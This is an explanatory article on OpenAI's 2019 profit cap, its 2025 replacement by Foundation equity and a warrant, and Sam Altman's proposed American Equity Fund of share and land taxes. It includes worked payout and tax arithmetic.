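# OpenAI's profit cap and Sam Altman's American Equity Fund

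## How OpenAI's profit cap worked, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's profit cap and the American Equity Fund are two plans for sharing the money that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might earn. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, adopted the cap in 2019. Investors could receive up to a fixed multiple of what they had invested, and a charity would receive anything above that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the fund in 2021 to pay every American adult a yearly dividend from taxes on companies and land.

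Most people live mainly on wages, and both plans address the worry that if software comes to do their work, the income will go to whoever owns the software. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues argued in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) that automation raises the return to capital while few people own much capital, so shareholders could receive a larger share of total income at the expense of workers.

Equity is ownership in shares. Someone who holds 1% of a company's shares has a claim on 1% of its value, however large that value becomes. If the company issues new shares to other people, the 1% shrinks, which is called dilution. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners contribute money and receive what their contracts promise. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend its money on its stated purpose. It can still be the general partner of a business, and it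 then controls that business whatever its own share of the profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted AI firms to promise voluntarily to donate part of any extremely large profits, before any firm came near such sums. Their Windfall Clause bases the donation on a firm's profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond. In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes about $488 billion. Signing early is cheap because such profits are unlikely. Assuming a 1% chance of them, they estimated the expected cost at about $649 million in today's money. They granted that taxation might be better overall, but a firm can sign a promise without waiting for a political majority.

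### The March 2019 structure

OpenAI had already written a promise of this kind into its investors' contracts. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, which fell short. In March 2019 it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission (OpenAI, 2019). That mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most economically useful work as well as a person, benefits everyone.

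OpenAI set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. The charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, became the general partner. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a cap on what each could receive. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times the sum invested for first-round investors only, though people often describe "100x" as the cap for the whole company. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell, and it negotiated the cap with each partner separately and in advance.

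Every investor and employee also signed an agreement putting OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI said, for example, that to avoid a competitive race it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors then received nothing.

The nonprofit's board decided on payouts to investors and employees. OpenAI named these among the decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, so only board members without a financial stake in the partnership could vote on them. Only a minority of the board could hold such a stake at any one time.

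This was a sensible rule against self-dealing, but it gave outsiders little they could rely on. OpenAI said it "may update" the structure as the world changed, named no beneficiary beyond its own charity, and gave no date. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published in November 2023, it also reserved the right to reinvest all its profits until then.

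### The payout rule

In simplified form the arithmetic needs four quantities. Let D be everything the partnership has paid out so far, s an investor's share of those payouts, I the sum invested and m the agreed multiple. Then:

Investor receives: the smaller of s × D and m × I

Nonprofit receives: D minus the payments to all investors and employees

When TechCrunch reported the announcement, it used the example of an investor who puts in $10 million at 100x and so has a cap of $1 billion. Suppose this investor is entitled to 1% of payouts.

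| Total payouts | 1% of payouts | Investor receives | Excess, to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | none |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | none |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Up to $100 billion, the cap makes no difference, and the investor does as well as an ordinary shareholder with 1%. Past that point, the investor gets nothing more. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, a signatory always keeps at least half of each additional dollar.

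The cap counted only money paid out to investors, not the paper value of their stakes, which is calculated from the price the latest investors paid. Even if the company's valuation rose a hundredfold, first investors who had received no payouts would have used none of their cap.

Valuation is also a misleading guide because later funding rounds dilute early investors' stakes. Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and later rounds diluted the stake to 0.4%. When the company's valuation has grown a hundredfold to $100 billion, the stake is worth $400 million, only forty times the investment. Part of the growth in valuation is cash from new investors. The partnership would have to pay out $250 billion before this investor reached the cap, compared with $100 billion if the stake had not been diluted.

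One investor on these terms, the University of Michigan, became publicly known in 2026 during the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company and Microsoft. Michigan had invested $20 million early on, and its contracts set a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion. That amount was a ceiling on payment, and it would have been $2 billion on the day Michigan invested, when the stake might still have ended up worth nothing. The Next Web's report on the court documents mistakenly treated it as the stake's current value.

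### Microsoft, the later caps and the 20% increase

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that this investment was not part of the 100x round and that later investors would have different caps. The terms became public gradually, mostly through journalists and then in court.

In January 2023, as Microsoft prepared to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, Fortune (2023) relayed a Semafor report on the terms. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its investment. After that, it would hold 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Two weeks later, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gave the profit ceilings, based on documents Fortune had seen. The first investors would get their original capital back before anyone else. Microsoft would then take its 75% until it had recovered $13 billion, and 49% until it had made $92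 billion. The other venture investors and the employees would share 49% until they had earned about $150 billion. As each group reached its ceiling, its share would revert to the nonprofit.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had met its obligations to investors and employees.

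The reported terms are enough to estimate roughly when the charity would have received its money. The table below assumes that the $92 billion is Microsoft's total and that the other 25% in the first stage goes to the other investors and employees. It leaves out the small sum owed first to the earliest backers. Figures are rounded and in billions of dollars.

| Total payouts | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit |
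|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 179 | 92 | 83 | 3 |
| 315 | 92 | 150 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 150 | 758 |

The nonprofit would get about $3 billion of the first $179 billion in profit, but three quarters of the first trillion. Almost all of its potential gain therefore depended on OpenAI reaching a level of profit that looked remote at the time. By Kahn's figures, the company expected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million for 2022.

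Evidence at the trial broadly confirmed the reports. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the $92 billion figure appeared in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. That is about seven times the $13 billion invested, so multiples had fallen far below the original 100. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy every capped claim. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that this total included a capped claim of $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, against intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The nonprofit's cap was therefore exactly 100 times the value of that property, the same multiple as the first-round cap.

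Schizer also had the nonprofit receive the residual only after all the capped claims were paid, while in Kahn's account each group's share reverts to the nonprofit when that group reaches its cap. Under Schizer's version, the nonprofit would have about $46 billion at the $315 billion mark instead of $73 billion, and the figure in the trillion-dollar row would hardly change.

A later rule change mattered more than any of these details. The Economist reported in 2023 that the change would raise the cap by 20% a year starting in 2025, but did not say whether the increases would compound. If they do, a 100x cap becomes 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619x, after ten increases. If each increase is instead 20% of the original cap, the cap becomes 300x. The Microsoft memo shown in court supports the report, at least for Microsoft, whose $92 billion was to grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from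 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Musk's lawyer told the court that the target would more than double in under four years, which assumes compounding.

There is a fair case for some increase, because a fixed cap loses value while investors wait, and OpenAI could make them wait as long as it liked. To an investor who wants 10% a year, $1 billion paid after twenty years is worth about $149 million at the start. But 20% is a high rate, and as Schizer pointed out, each increase reduced the residual that would otherwise go to the nonprofit.

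If the rule covered all $275 billion of claims and OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, eight annual increases of 20% would raise the claims to about $1.18 trillion, leaving nothing of the $758 billion in the last row of the table. A ceiling that rises this fast works more like a guaranteed rate of return. The charity gains only if the money available for payouts grows faster than 20% a year while investors wait. The rule was in effect for less than a year, because OpenAI replaced the capped claims with conventional equity in October 2025.

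### Was 100x too high to matter?

People objected to the size of the cap on the day OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch reported a concern that the partnership was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, made a similar point on the witness stand seven years later. He had testified earlier that OpenAI had broken no agreement so long as it capped investors' profits. Asked about this, he said that "it depends on how high the cap is", and that with a very high cap OpenAI was really a for-profit (Fortune, 2026).

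OpenAI had already answered in its announcement that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff. Greg Brockman, another founder, went further, saying that "all but a fraction is returned to the world" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*).

The 100x cap is easier to defend as compensation for risk than it looks. An investor in 2019 who expected either to reach the cap in fifteen years or to lose everything, and who wanted a return of 10% a year, would have needed a chance of success above about 4% at 100x, 21% at 20x, or 42% at 10x. Few people then would have given a research laboratory without a product a 42% chance of returning ten times their money. TechCrunch called the first round's multiple a carrot for investors willing to take more risk.

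OpenAI could have earned enough to reach the cap. The $275 billion needed to pay everyone in full was a little over three years of profit for a company the size of Microsoft, which made $85 billion before tax in the twelve months before its 2023 deal. That is a lot for a start-up to earn, but other technology companies have done it. A footnote to *How much do markets value Open AI?* gives a comparison that makes reaching the cap look nearly impossible, since a hundred times OpenAI's $19 billion valuation is about what Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was worth when it listed its shares. But OpenAI gave the 100x cap only to its first round of investors, years before it reached that valuation.

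The 100x multiple also applied to very little of the money. In addition to Michigan's $20 million, Pignolet, in The Detroit News, mentions $50 million from Khosla Ventures and the Aphorism Foundation at about the same time. If all of that carried the first-round multiple, its combined ceiling was $7 billion, or under 3% of the total. Cutting the multiple to 20x would have freed $5.6 billion for the nonprofit. A lower multiple can delay the nonprofit's residual more than a higher one if it applies to a much larger investment. Most of the money due to others before the nonprofit received its residual was Microsoft's $92 billion and the $150 billion for later investors and staff, all agreed after the argument about 100x had died down.

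Brockman's promise holds up less well. With $275 billion of claims ahead of it, the residual is about 8% of payouts if OpenAI distributes $300 billion, 73% if it distributes $1 trillion, and 90% only if it distributes $2.75 trillion. "All but a fraction" would therefore have been true only if OpenAI became far more profitable than any company had ever been. Investors and employees would have taken nearly everything if it had merely become one of the most successful companies in the world.

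OpenAI's reply also compared the value the company would create with the money it would owe, which are different things. Users usually get most of the value of a useful technology, and competition lowers prices further. OpenAI could have created trillions of dollars of value, kept $200 billion of it as profit and left its charity with a few billion. Society would still have gained from cheaper and better services, but the profit cap would have contributed almost nothing to that gain.

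## How the 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with shares

OpenAI began removing the profit cap years before it had any profits. In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to take the business out of the nonprofit board's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, and under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. In December OpenAI announced that the business would become a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and that the nonprofit would stop overseeing it.

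On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed its plan on oversight and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also own shares in it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to pressure from Jennings and from Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in his newsletter, Obsolete, that many people saw it as a victory for OpenAI's critics. But OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong companies competing.

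Microsoft could also have blocked the change, and it negotiated its own terms. It kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach human level. The earlier contract would have let OpenAI end that access by declaring that it had built AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive supplier.

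### The shares and the warrant

The deal closed on October 28, 2025. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, the Foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI's valuation was about $500 billion, so the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. All these shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

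The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that level on that date, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but, as Transformer pointed out, did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

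The milestone is a tenfold rise in the share price, which is harder to reach than the tenfold rise in the company's value, to $5 trillion, that people often describe. When a company sells new shares, the cash adds to its valuation without raising the price of each share. If OpenAI has 30% more shares in 2040 than at the closing, the company will have to be worth $6.5 trillion for the share price to have risen tenfold.

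It is also unclear how much the warrant would be worth. Obsolete cites a report by The Information, based on someone involved in the talks, that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. If that is the milestone price, the right is worth nothing at the milestone, since anyone could buy shares at the same price, and it gains value only if the shares rise further. The report can be correct only if the Foundation can buy the shares for much less than the milestone price or get them for free.

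### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the deal, on largely overlapping conditions. The fullest list is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the day before the deal closed.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also give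 the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

These powers are real, but mostly the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director not also on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to add a second such director. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, told Obsolete that this overlap greatly weakens the power to hire and fire directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, was less worried, because the attorneys general can enforce the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission.

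The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock. It must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before consenting to a sale of the company, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. He would then have time to go to court, though the memorandum does not give him a veto.

The conditions deal much less with money. Neither attorney general set a minimum for the Foundation's stake in the company, an amount it must give away each year, or a date by which it must start giving. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the charity. Neither set out how the Foundation's 26% was calculated.

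### The old rule and the new one

A simple model gives a sense of what the charity gained and lost. Let V be everything OpenAI eventually distributes to the people and organisations with a claim on it, in trillions of dollars, and suppose that the capped claims add up to $1 trillion. Then:

Old rule: the nonprofit receives max(0, V − 1)

New rule: the Foundation receives 0.26 × V

| Total distributed (V) | Old rule | New rule |
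|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | none | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | none | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity does better with shares than under the cap if OpenAI distributes less than about $1.35 trillion, and far worse if OpenAI distributes much more. The old rule gave the charity every dollar above the first trillion, while its shares give it 26 cents of each dollar distributed.

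The $1 trillion figure is an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the total of the caps as they stood in October 2025. The claims came to $275 billion under the 2023 agreement, and OpenAI raised a good deal of money after that. Even without new investors, the yearly 20% increases, if compounded, would have brought the claims close to $1 trillion after seven years.

The result depends heavily on the total of the claims. The charity gets the same amount under either rule when V equals that total divided by 0.74. With claims of $275 billion, the crossing point is $372 billion, which is less than the company's valuation on the day the deal closed. With claims of $2 trillion, it is $2.7 trillion. Judging whether the charity got a fair price therefore requires knowing roughly how large the claims were and how fast they would have grown before OpenAI could pay them.

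The model also treats the caps as fixed, though each year of waiting would have raised the crossing point. It ignores dilution too, which has already started. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the new investors got about 14% of the company and the Foundation's share fell from 26% to about 22%. This is an estimate, because OpenAI gives the 26% only as of the closing, and shares issued to employees would lower the Foundation's share further. At 22%, the Foundation would get $1.1 trillion of a $5 trillion total. Selling more capped stakes would also have left the charity with less under the old rule, since each new investor's claim would have been paid before the charity received the residual.

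The warrant increases the Foundation's total, but probably not enough to change the conclusion from the bottom row of the table. If The Information's source is right, the warrant could be worth as much as $900 billion when OpenAI is worth $5 trillion. At that value, the Foundation would have $2.2 trillion, a little over half of what it would get under the old rule.

### Was it a good trade?

OpenAI's main argument was that it could not raise enough money with the cap in place. It made this argument in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta answering a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations that wanted him to protect the charity's assets. The letter said that many potential investors had declined to invest because the old structure offered no "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that those who did invest had made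 their money conditional on a change. Its rivals did not have this difficulty. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion.

If this is right, the table undervalues the new rule because it assumes that V is the same in both columns. V could be larger under the new rule, and a quarter of a large company can be worth more than the whole residual of one that ran out of money.

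Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disagreed, arguing that a cap of 100 times the sum invested does not really constrain fundraising. That is plausible, but a cap closer to Microsoft's, which was about seven times its investment, might well matter to an investor choosing between OpenAI and an uncapped competitor. A better reason to doubt OpenAI's account is that the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself, which was seeking permission to restructure at the time. OpenAI raised $122 billion five months after the restructuring closed, which fits its account, but investors were also putting large sums into other AI companies.

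The other argument for the change is about timing. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The model supports this claim, because with $1 trillion of capped claims the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion. OpenAI is far from paying out anything, and could burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to figures from The Information relayed by Radar Digital. A shareholder in a loss-making company can still sell shares if there is a buyer, whereas a claim on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid is much harder to sell.

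Critics of the deal care most about the bottom row of the table. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history and argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He argued partly that control of a company is itself worth perhaps 20 to 40% of the shares, before counting any profits above the cap. That argument looks weaker now that the Foundation has kept control, since investors need not compensate it for something they did not get, but this does not affect his argument about the profits above the cap.

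Obsolete illustrates the sums at stake with the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. On Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's market share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the model, the charity would then get $29.9 trillion with the old rule and about $8 trillion with the new one. Such an outcome may be very unlikely, but even a small chance of a very large payout can favor the old rule. Suppose OpenAI will distribute either $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion. The old rule then has the higher expected value for the charity if the chance of $5 trillion is above roughly 5%.

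A charity should consider more than expected value. A first $130 billion can do more good than another $130 billion added to several trillion, which favours the shares. But the cap was designed for extreme outcomes. If AI companies ever earn tens of trillions of dollars, it will probably be because software does much of the work that people now do for a living, and the public would need the money most then.

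The residual should be valued at a discount, possibly a large one, though critics tend to treat it as guaranteed. OpenAI had reserved the right to reinvest its profits and to update the structure, and it would have had to honour the promise when trillions of dollars depended on breaking it. OpenAI would find this argument slightly awkward to use in its defence, because it implies that the original promise was never worth very much.

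Lovely also argues that, because the caps only bind if OpenAI does extremely well, investors would not have fought to remove them unless they now saw a real chance of reaching them. In the model, if OpenAI distributes $500 billion, investors and employees together get $370 billion under the new rule, whereas they would have received all of it under the old one. They agreed to this, perhaps because they expected a total far above $1.35 trillion, as Lovely infers. They may also have wanted shares they could one day sell on a stock exchange, and an end to contracts under which the nonprofit's board decided when, if ever, they got paid.

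Altman's own explanation also doesn't account for why OpenAI went to so much trouble to remove the cap. If competition between many AI companies keeps profits modest, the cap would seldom have limited investors' returns, so the charity would have lost little from its removal and investors would have gained little.

### What the Foundation owns and what it has spent

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring and reported its contents on December 1, 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation had. That total consisted of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million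 during the year.

Nearly all of that went to 208 American nonprofits through one programme, announced in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). Their work includes job training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

The $167 billion is an estimate of what the Foundation's claims on one private company were worth on one day. About a sixth of it is for share rights, which may be worth nothing in 2040 if they are the warrant. Other organisations received the $41 million, which is about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. Spending has since picked up. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according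 to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

This is fast growth for a charity that had $14 million two years ago, and it would be odd to expect it to spend billions well in its first year. Still, $1 billion is 0.6% of the year-end assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it counts as a public charity. Taylor also announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI, but gave no date by which the Foundation would spend it.

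A stock market listing would make it easier to turn shares into grants. OpenAI took the first formal step on June 8, 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft registration document to the US securities regulator (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad moment to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI is aiming for the first half of 2027.

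Meanwhile, OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November. It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. At $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion on paper. A listing would replace such estimates with a daily market price. It would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus naming its largest shareholders and their percentages, which would show the current size of the Foundation's stake, originally 26%.

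Musk's lawsuit was the last serious legal threat to the new structure. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Fortune (2026), the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The restructuring therefore stands without a court ruling on its merits. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timeliness of his claims was a question of fact, and the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding.

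## How the American Equity Fund would work

Altman (2021) proposed a national American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, while OpenAI still had its profit cap. The plan would not cap anyone's returns, and he described it as "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". Moore's law is the observation that for decades computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman expects AI to make most other things cheaper in a similar way, because wages make up much of their cost. But if wages fall, income moves from people who work to people who own companies and land. He therefore wants to tax companies and land directly and make every citizen an owner.

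Four years earlier, in *American Equity*, Altman had suggested paying every adult citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP). The payments would start at a few hundred dollars and rise to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. He said little about which taxes would fund them.

Altman's 2021 plan would finance the American Equity Fund with two taxes. Every company above a certain valuation, which Altman does not specify, would give the fund new shares each year worth 2.5% of its market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year in dollars. All citizens over 18 would receive a yearly payment in dollars and shares, which they could use however they liked. They could not sell their future payments or borrow against them, which would prevent someone in debt from giving up decades of income for one lump sum.

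The taxes would start low and reach 2.5% only once GDP had grown 50% after the law passed. Altman notes that the economy took 13 years to grow 50% to its 2019 level, though he expects AI to make growth much faster. The 13-year figure matches GDP in current dollars, which suggests that inflation would count towards the target. If the law counted only growth after inflation, and that growth averaged 2% a year, reaching the full rate would take about 20 years.

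Congress could change the rates as it can with any other tax. Altman worries voters would keep awarding themselves more money, so he suggests a constitutional amendment to set the allowed range for the rates. If the range had a lower limit above zero, the amendment would also stop a later Congress from abolishing the taxes. OpenAI's charity never had protection that strong for its share of the profits.

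### Why tax shares and land?

Companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. Altman argues that a tax paid in shares avoids this problem. It would also give citizens, companies and investors a common interest in a higher share price. He concedes that the government would have to stop that interest from overriding the protection of the environment and human rights.

Companies can pay this tax in shares, so they don't need cash. A profits tax would raise nothing from OpenAI while it loses money, but the fund would receive about $21 billion of OpenAI shares a year at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. That is only about $85 for each of 250 million adults, so the plan has to tax the whole economy, not just AI companies.

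Altman takes the case for taxing land from Henry George, an American political economist of the late 1800s. A plot in a city is valuable mainly because of the transport, businesses and parks around it. Its owner built none of these, so it is fair for the owner to share the value with the people who did. Economists also like the tax because the supply of land is fixed, so taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, whereas taxing houses means fewer are built.

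The land tax would work best if it excluded buildings, but it can be hard to value land separately from the buildings on it. If it proves too hard, Altman would tax both together at a lower rate. Federal assessors or local governments would value the property. Local governments might undervalue their own residents' property, so if sale prices in an area differed too much from the official values, every property there would be revalued.

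### The arithmetic

Altman values American companies at about $50 trillion and privately held land at $30 trillion. He assumes that both values will double in ten years and that the new taxes will lower them by 15%.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Doubled after ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
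| After a 15% fall | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 in shares | $5,100 in cash | $13,600 |

Altman gives the total as $13,500. In the calculation, the fund pays out everything it collects each year, so it would build up no reserve, and payments would stop soon after the taxes did. The calculation also includes every company, although the plan exempts those below the threshold.

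The calculation applies the full 2.5% rate after ten years, but the phase-in would reach that rate by then only if GDP grew by at least 4.1% a year. At the growth rate Altman cites, it would take three years longer.

Altman also expects $13,500 to buy much more than it does now, because technology will have cut prices. That is plausible for goods that machines can make. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, was more cautious about services such as healthcare and education, which depend heavily on human contact. Housing is a problem too, since Altman predicts that land prices will rise faster than they have in the past.

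### What existing owners would lose

Each year the existing shareholders would keep 97.5% of their stake in a company. After ten years they would have 0.975¹⁰, or about 78% of it, and after 27 years about half. If the company doubled in value over the ten years, their stake would still be worth 1.55 times what it was at the start. Citizens who kept the shares they received would face the same dilution in later years.

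Investors would see all this coming, and would pay less for shares as soon as they expected the law to pass. A standard formula gives an idea of how much less. Let D be what an asset pays its owners in the next year, r the yearly return that investors require, g the rate at which the payments grow, and t the tax rate. Then:

Value without the tax: D / (r − g)

Value with the tax: D / (r − g + t)

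If r − g is 4%, a tax of 2.5% reduces the value to 4/6.5 of what it was, a fall of about 38%. This assumes that the tax starts at the full rate, that everyone expects it to be permanent, and that it changes neither the payments nor the return investors require. For the fall to be 15%, Altman's figure, either r − g would have to be about 14%, which is very high, or investors would have to expect Congress to repeal the tax after roughly eight years.

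With a 38% fall, the yearly payment after ten years would be about $9,800 instead of $13,600. The phase-in would soften the initial fall, because investors would discount a tax that was still years away. Expectations of rapid growth would make the fall larger. If AI raised g enough to bring r − g down to 2%, the same tax would leave assets worth 56% less than they would be without it.

Altman says prices would recover in only a few years. If they grow by 7% a year, they would regain a 15% loss in a little over two years and a 38% loss in about seven. But the owners would still be that much poorer than they would have been without the tax. Their loss is mostly a transfer to the public, which would receive the corresponding shares and rents in future. It would fall on whoever owns the assets when investors learn of the tax, since later buyers would pay the lower price.

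### Avoidance, offshoring and payouts

Altman defended the plan at a 2022 seminar with Gale, which GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). He told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his policy ideas were probably bad and he had meant them as a starting point.

Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner. He agreed that the income tax falls more and more on labour, and he thought companies and land were good things to tax. But he worried that if the government taxed only some kinds of wealth, people would avoid the tax by moving their money into others, such as bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he had given up some fairness to get a tax that the government could run. Companies have public share prices, and yachts do not grow in value year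 after year. This answer is good for yachts but weaker for bank accounts, because they pay interest.

Private companies have no daily share price, and a tax on public companies alone would give firms a reason to stay private. Altman proposes letting the tax build up for a limited number of years at private companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. They would pay it in shares when they went public, or in cash if they stayed private for a long time. The fund would still need to agree on a value for these companies in the meantime.

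Companies might also leave the country. Altman's essay proposes "a simple test" based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America, and Robert Long asked at the seminar how this would work. Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped every country would eventually adopt the same rate, but admitted this was probably unrealistic. Gale thought the problem could be solved because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. For example, a company with 40% of its revenue in America could owe 40% of the full rate, or 1% of its value a year. Collecting that in cash should be easier than making a foreign company issue shares.

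Altman thinks a larger problem is that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. Suppose a company can invest $100 of profit at 6% a year. After the fund takes its 2.5%, the owners' return is about 3.4%. If they can earn 4% on government bonds, which the fund does not tax, they would rather have the $100 now, and the company would not make the 6% investment. Existing taxes on dividends discourage such payouts, but a shareholder pays those taxes once, while the fund's tax is due every year. Altman's only safeguard is to keep the rate well below the average growth rate of companies.

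Gale would instead consider a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, combined with a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. This would avoid most of the difficulties above, including the need to value land and private companies. He said his research had found the combination could be more progressive than the income tax. But it would not make anyone an owner, and it would not tax money that billionaires save.

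### The constitutional problem

The land tax has a legal problem that Altman's essay does not mention. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their populations. In *Moore v. United States*, the Supreme Court (2024) described direct taxes as those on persons or property, and a tax on land is one of the clearest examples.

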